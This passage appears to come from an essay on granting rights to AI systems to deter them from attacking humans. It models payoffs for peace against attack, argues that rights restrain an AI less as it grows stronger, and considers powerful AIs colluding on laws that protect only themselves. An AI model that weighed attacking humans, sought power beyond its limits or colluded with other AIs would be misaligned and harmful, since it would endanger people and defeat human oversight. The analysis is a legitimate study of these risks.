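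The AI also has to believe that its rights will last. If it thinks there is an even chance that humans will soon take them away and leave it with 5, peace is worth only 22.5 on average, barely more than the 20 it could expect from attacking with a 30 per cent chance of success. A government could make its promise more believable by letting independent courts enforce contracts with AI systems even when the government lost.

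Rights seem less likely to restrain an AI that becomes much stronger. An AI that can keep its earnings can buy more computers and hire people to work for it. If an attack then has an 80 per cent chance of success, it is worth 70 to the AI, while peace is still worth only 40. Humans could try to prevent this by limiting how much AI systems own, but the limits would also make peace less valuable to those systems. So rights seem most useful while AI systems still need human labour or protection, and humans would have to use that time to find another way to protect themselves afterwards.

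A legal system shared by many AIs might last longer. Each would need the law to protect its property from the others, and an AI that robbed humans might damage rules it also relied on. But powerful AIs could agree on laws that protected only themselves, like the gang of thieves in Plato's *Republic*.
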